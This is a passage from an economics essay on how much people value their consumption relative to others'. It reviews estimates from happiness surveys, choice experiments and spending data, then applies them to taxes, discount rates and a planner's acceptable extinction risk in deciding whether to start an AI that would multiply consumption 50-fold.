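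Data on spending have the same problem. Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 studies. The average was 0.4, but studies of national totals averaged 0.6 and studies of individual households only 0.1. The gap was still 0.5 after they controlled for 30 other differences between the studies. National spending may look habitual partly because millions of households react to news at different times. In a working-paper version, they also found that estimates are usually higher when the habit comes from other people's consumption instead of one's own.

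In *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, Enrichetta Ravina estimated both effects together from the spending of American credit-card holders. She found a weight of 0.29 on the reference group's consumption and 0.50 on the household's own past consumption. Because the study uses real spending and separates the two effects, 0.29 is probably the best estimate of ζ from economic behaviour.

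| Evidence | How researchers obtain ζ | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness surveys | Effect of others' income divided by effect of one's own | 0.67 to 1 |
| Choices between two societies | Income that people would give up to be ahead | About 0.5 |
| Stock returns and national spending | Value that makes a model fit interest rates or the smoothness of spending | About 0.6, including habits |
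| Household spending | Same method, with data on individual households | 0.1 for habits on average, 0.29 for others' consumption in one study |

In Jones's simple model, the planner never starts the AI if ζ is 0.4 or more, and these values fall on both sides of that threshold.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers who use happiness data usually have to guess whom people compare themselves with, and the guess affects the answer. *Relative Income and Subjective Well-being*, which uses large surveys from the United States and other countries, measured comparison income in three ways. The effect was larger when a machine-learning method predicted comparison income from each person's characteristics than when it was the median income of demographically similar people or of people in the same area. Kudrna's *Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well-Being* tested more than 300 measures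 of the comparison group's standing on over 30,000 British and American adults, so researchers have many versions to choose from.

Each choice can also capture effects other than comparison, such as people's hopes of earning more later or better public services in rich areas.

Asking people directly whom they compare themselves with is more reliable. In the Chinese survey, 68% of rural respondents compared themselves mainly with people in their own village, and 11% with people outside it. *Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) found some evidence that Europeans compare themselves with the people they meet most often. *Direct Evidence for Income Comparisons and Subjective Well-Being across Reference Groups* (2015) used German data and linked more frequent comparison with colleagues, friends and people in the same occupation to lower wellbeing, but found no such link for neighbours.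 A study of neighbours could therefore miss much of the effect of comparison.

AI growth would make all these groups richer at once, so the planner needs the combined effect of every comparison people make. Clark and colleagues suggest that people may also enjoy living in a country that is ahead of others. Suppose that a person's own income has an effect of 1 on their happiness, that 0.6 of this comes from being ahead of compatriots, and that a rise in compatriots' incomes adds 0.2 by putting the country ahead of others. Researchers studying only that country would find that compatriots' incomes reduce happiness by only 0.4. If the whole world grew richer, no country would gain a lead, and the correct weight would be 0.6.

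Errors in measuring people's own incomes push up estimates of ζ, because they weaken the apparent effect of own income, while other people's income is averaged over many people and so contains less error. If the true effect of a person's own income is 0.25 and the effect of other people's income is 0.10, ζ is 0.4. If misreporting makes the effect of own income appear to be 0.125, ζ appears to be 0.8. Income is also a poor measure of consumption, and in Australian data wealth mattered at least as much as income. Brady, Curran and Carpiano found that relative income predicted health and wellbeing far better than absolute income, whose effect they mostly could not distinguish from zero. Taken literally, this makes ζ close to 1, but a person's relative and absolute income usually rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

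The opposite error is also possible, because happy people may get better jobs, which would make income seem to matter more than it does and lower the estimate of ζ.

Estimates also depend on who is sampled. In Akay and Martinsson's German data, the effect of similar people's incomes on life satisfaction averaged −0.20, but it was +0.13 for people in their twenties and −0.43 for people in their seventies. Studies of students and pensioners would therefore get different results even if they used the same method. Clark and colleagues report that a person's own income matters more in poor countries than in rich ones. If other people's incomes matter equally in both, ζ is lower in poor countries.

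The happiness estimates may also overstate how much relative consumption matters, if people with rich neighbours rate the same life by a stricter standard. Estimates from survey choices avoid that problem but rely on people imagining societies they have never lived in. No method has been used to test gains as large as 50-fold, and if Turri's alternative is right, the weight on relative consumption would rise as everyone got richer.

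### Values for taxes and discount rates

Economists who work on policy have mostly chosen moderate weights on relative consumption. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner put the weight at about 0.5 based on survey evidence and close to 1 based on happiness evidence. They cite work on taxes and public goods in which Wendner and Goulder settle on 0.2 to 0.4. Brekke and Howarth meant their 0.75 as an extreme case.

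If the weight ζ is 0.4, a worker who earns an extra dollar gains the whole dollar, but society gains only 60 cents, because the other 40 cents' worth comes at other people's expense. An income tax of 40% on the last dollar would make the worker's gain equal society's. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2009), in *Conspicuous Leisure*, show that this tax should be lower if people also compare their free time, because an hour off is then worth less to society than to the person who takes it. If people put a weight of 0.2 on others' free time, the tax falls to 25%. If the weight on consumption rises over time, so should the tax. By Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's formula, if consumption is untaxed today, an increase in ζ from 0.3 to 0.5 justifies a future consumption tax of 40%.

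Their main subject is how much a government should value benefits in the distant future. Economists usually set the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, which adds people's impatience to curvature times growth. Weitzman, in a well-known climate example, used 2% for impatience, 2 for curvature and 2% for growth, which gives 6% a year. Stern's review of climate policy used 0.1%, 1 and 1.3%, which gives 1.4%.

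Johansson-Stenman and Sterner point out that this rule uses the wrong curvature if people compare their consumption with others'. The curvature describes someone who gets richer alone, but the rule is applied to a society that gets richer together. They define a social curvature, which measures how cautious a person would be when gambling on behalf of everybody. If ζ is 0.5 and people compare by ratio, Weitzman's curvature of 2 becomes a social curvature of 1.5 and the discount rate falls to 5%. If people instead care about the gap between their own consumption and half of everyone else's, the social curvature is 1 and the rate is 4%. At 4%, a benefit a century away is worth nearly seven times as much today as at 6%.

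Stern's discount rate stays at 1.4% under the ratio form, because when a person's curvature is 1, society's is also 1. Under the gap form, the rate falls to about 0.75%.

### One gamble on a 50-fold rise

The planner's choice about AI also concerns a society in which everyone gets richer together. The calculations from here on are new and combine the published formulas. In the one-off gamble above, AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 50, consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, and a year of life today is worth 6 units. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepted an extinction risk of up to 39% if people don't compare their consumption with others', and 28% at ζ = 0.4. With γ = 2 and the ratio form, a year of life after the growth is worth 7 − 1/50^(1−ζ) units. At ζ = 0.4 this is 6.90, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.90, or 13%.

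| Comparison weight ζ | Highest acceptable risk, log utility | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 8% |

Comparison lowers the acceptable risk a great deal if utility is close to logarithmic. A weight on comparison in the policy range of 0.2 to 0.4 lowers it from 39% to between 34% and 28%, and a happiness estimate of two thirds lowers it to 18%. With γ = 2, the same weights hardly change the acceptable risk, because utility has a ceiling of 7 with or without comparison. Comparison makes each step towards the ceiling smaller, but a 50-fold rise in consumption still gets people most of the way there.

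Comparison reduces the acceptable risk by a larger proportion when the gain is smaller. If AI only doubled consumption, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of 7.7% without comparison and 5.4% at ζ = 0.4, a reduction of about 30%. For the 50-fold rise, the reduction is about 7%.

Uncertainty about γ therefore matters more than uncertainty about ζ. If people don't compare their consumption with others', moving from logarithmic utility to γ = 2 lowers the acceptable risk from 39% to 14%. Under logarithmic utility, no comparison weight up to 0.7 lowers it that far. The evidence on γ is no more settled than the evidence on ζ. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner cite studies of household spending that put γ at 1 or slightly above, and a study that found about 2.5 to 3 for people who own shares but 1 to 1.2 for people who own bonds. In another sample, the average was above 3 and the median was 0.9.

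All these figures assume that people compare their consumption, but not their survival, with other people's. If they compared both equally, the acceptable risk under logarithmic utility would go back to 39% for any ζ below 1.

### Counting the same thing twice

The table treats γ and ζ as separate, but an estimate of γ may already reflect some comparison with others. Someone who turns down a gamble on their own income may do so partly because extra money matters less as they get richer, and partly because losing would leave them behind their friends. A researcher who infers γ from that choice attributes all the caution to the curvature of utility. If everyone shared the gamble, nobody would fall behind, so the person should be less cautious.

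How much less depends on how people compare. Suppose that people's own gambles imply γ = 2 and that ζ is 0.4. Under the ratio form, the social curvature is 1.6 and the acceptable risk is 13%, as in the table. If people care about the gap instead, the social curvature is only 1.2 and the acceptable risk is 21%, which is higher than the 14% for people who don't compare. Comparison reduces the initial value of growth by 40%, but it also makes the value of further growth fall much more slowly, and for a 50-fold rise the second effect is larger.

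The acceptable risk is different if curvature is estimated from a whole economy's saving. When everyone's consumption rises together, saving depends on γ̃, so an estimate of 2 is already the social curvature. But the factor 1−ζ cancels out of saving decisions, as the folk theorem shows, so the planner still has to apply it. The acceptable risk is then 9%, the same as with Wendner's form.

Another reason Jones chose a γ above 1 was that he would refuse the one-in-three gamble himself. If he would refuse partly because being 55 times richer would be less exciting when everyone else was too, his γ already accounts for comparison with others. Subtracting 40% of the gain would then count that comparison twice, and the planner should accept a 14% risk.

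| Source of the estimate γ = 2 | Social curvature | Highest acceptable risk at ζ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People's own gambles, comparison by ratio | 1.6 | 13% |
| People's own gambles, comparison by gap | 1.2 | 21% |
| Saving in the whole economy | 2 | 9% |
| Judgements about everyone getting richer | 2 | 14% |

Comparison can also reduce the gains from general growth by the same amount as greater curvature. Under Turri's alternative, with logarithmic utility, η = 0.5 and a weight that starts at 0.2, a 50-fold rise for everyone adds 1.53 units, the same as for people who never compared and had a γ of about 1.6. An economist who knew only how much general growth had improved people's lives could therefore report a γ of 1.6, which would already include the effect of comparison. A second economist might then add a weight of 0.2, counting comparison twice, and calculate an acceptable risk of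 17% instead of the correct 20%.

The same care applies to adaptation. Clark and colleagues combine the Chinese result, in which a third of the benefit of a raise survives when everyone gets it, with evidence that about 60% of the benefit of a raise fades within two years, which leaves about 13% of the initial effect. If people fail to foresee that they will adapt, ζ is 0.87, which with logarithmic utility gives an acceptable risk of about 8%. Observed values of life already allow for adaptation that people foresee, so if they do foresee it, the planner should use a ζ of two thirds and accept up to 18%.

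Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking people directly about gambles that everyone would share. The answers would already reflect any comparisons people make with others, so researchers would not have to estimate ζ and γ separately. But respondents would have to imagine a world 50 times richer than their own, and few could say with much confidence how they would feel in it.
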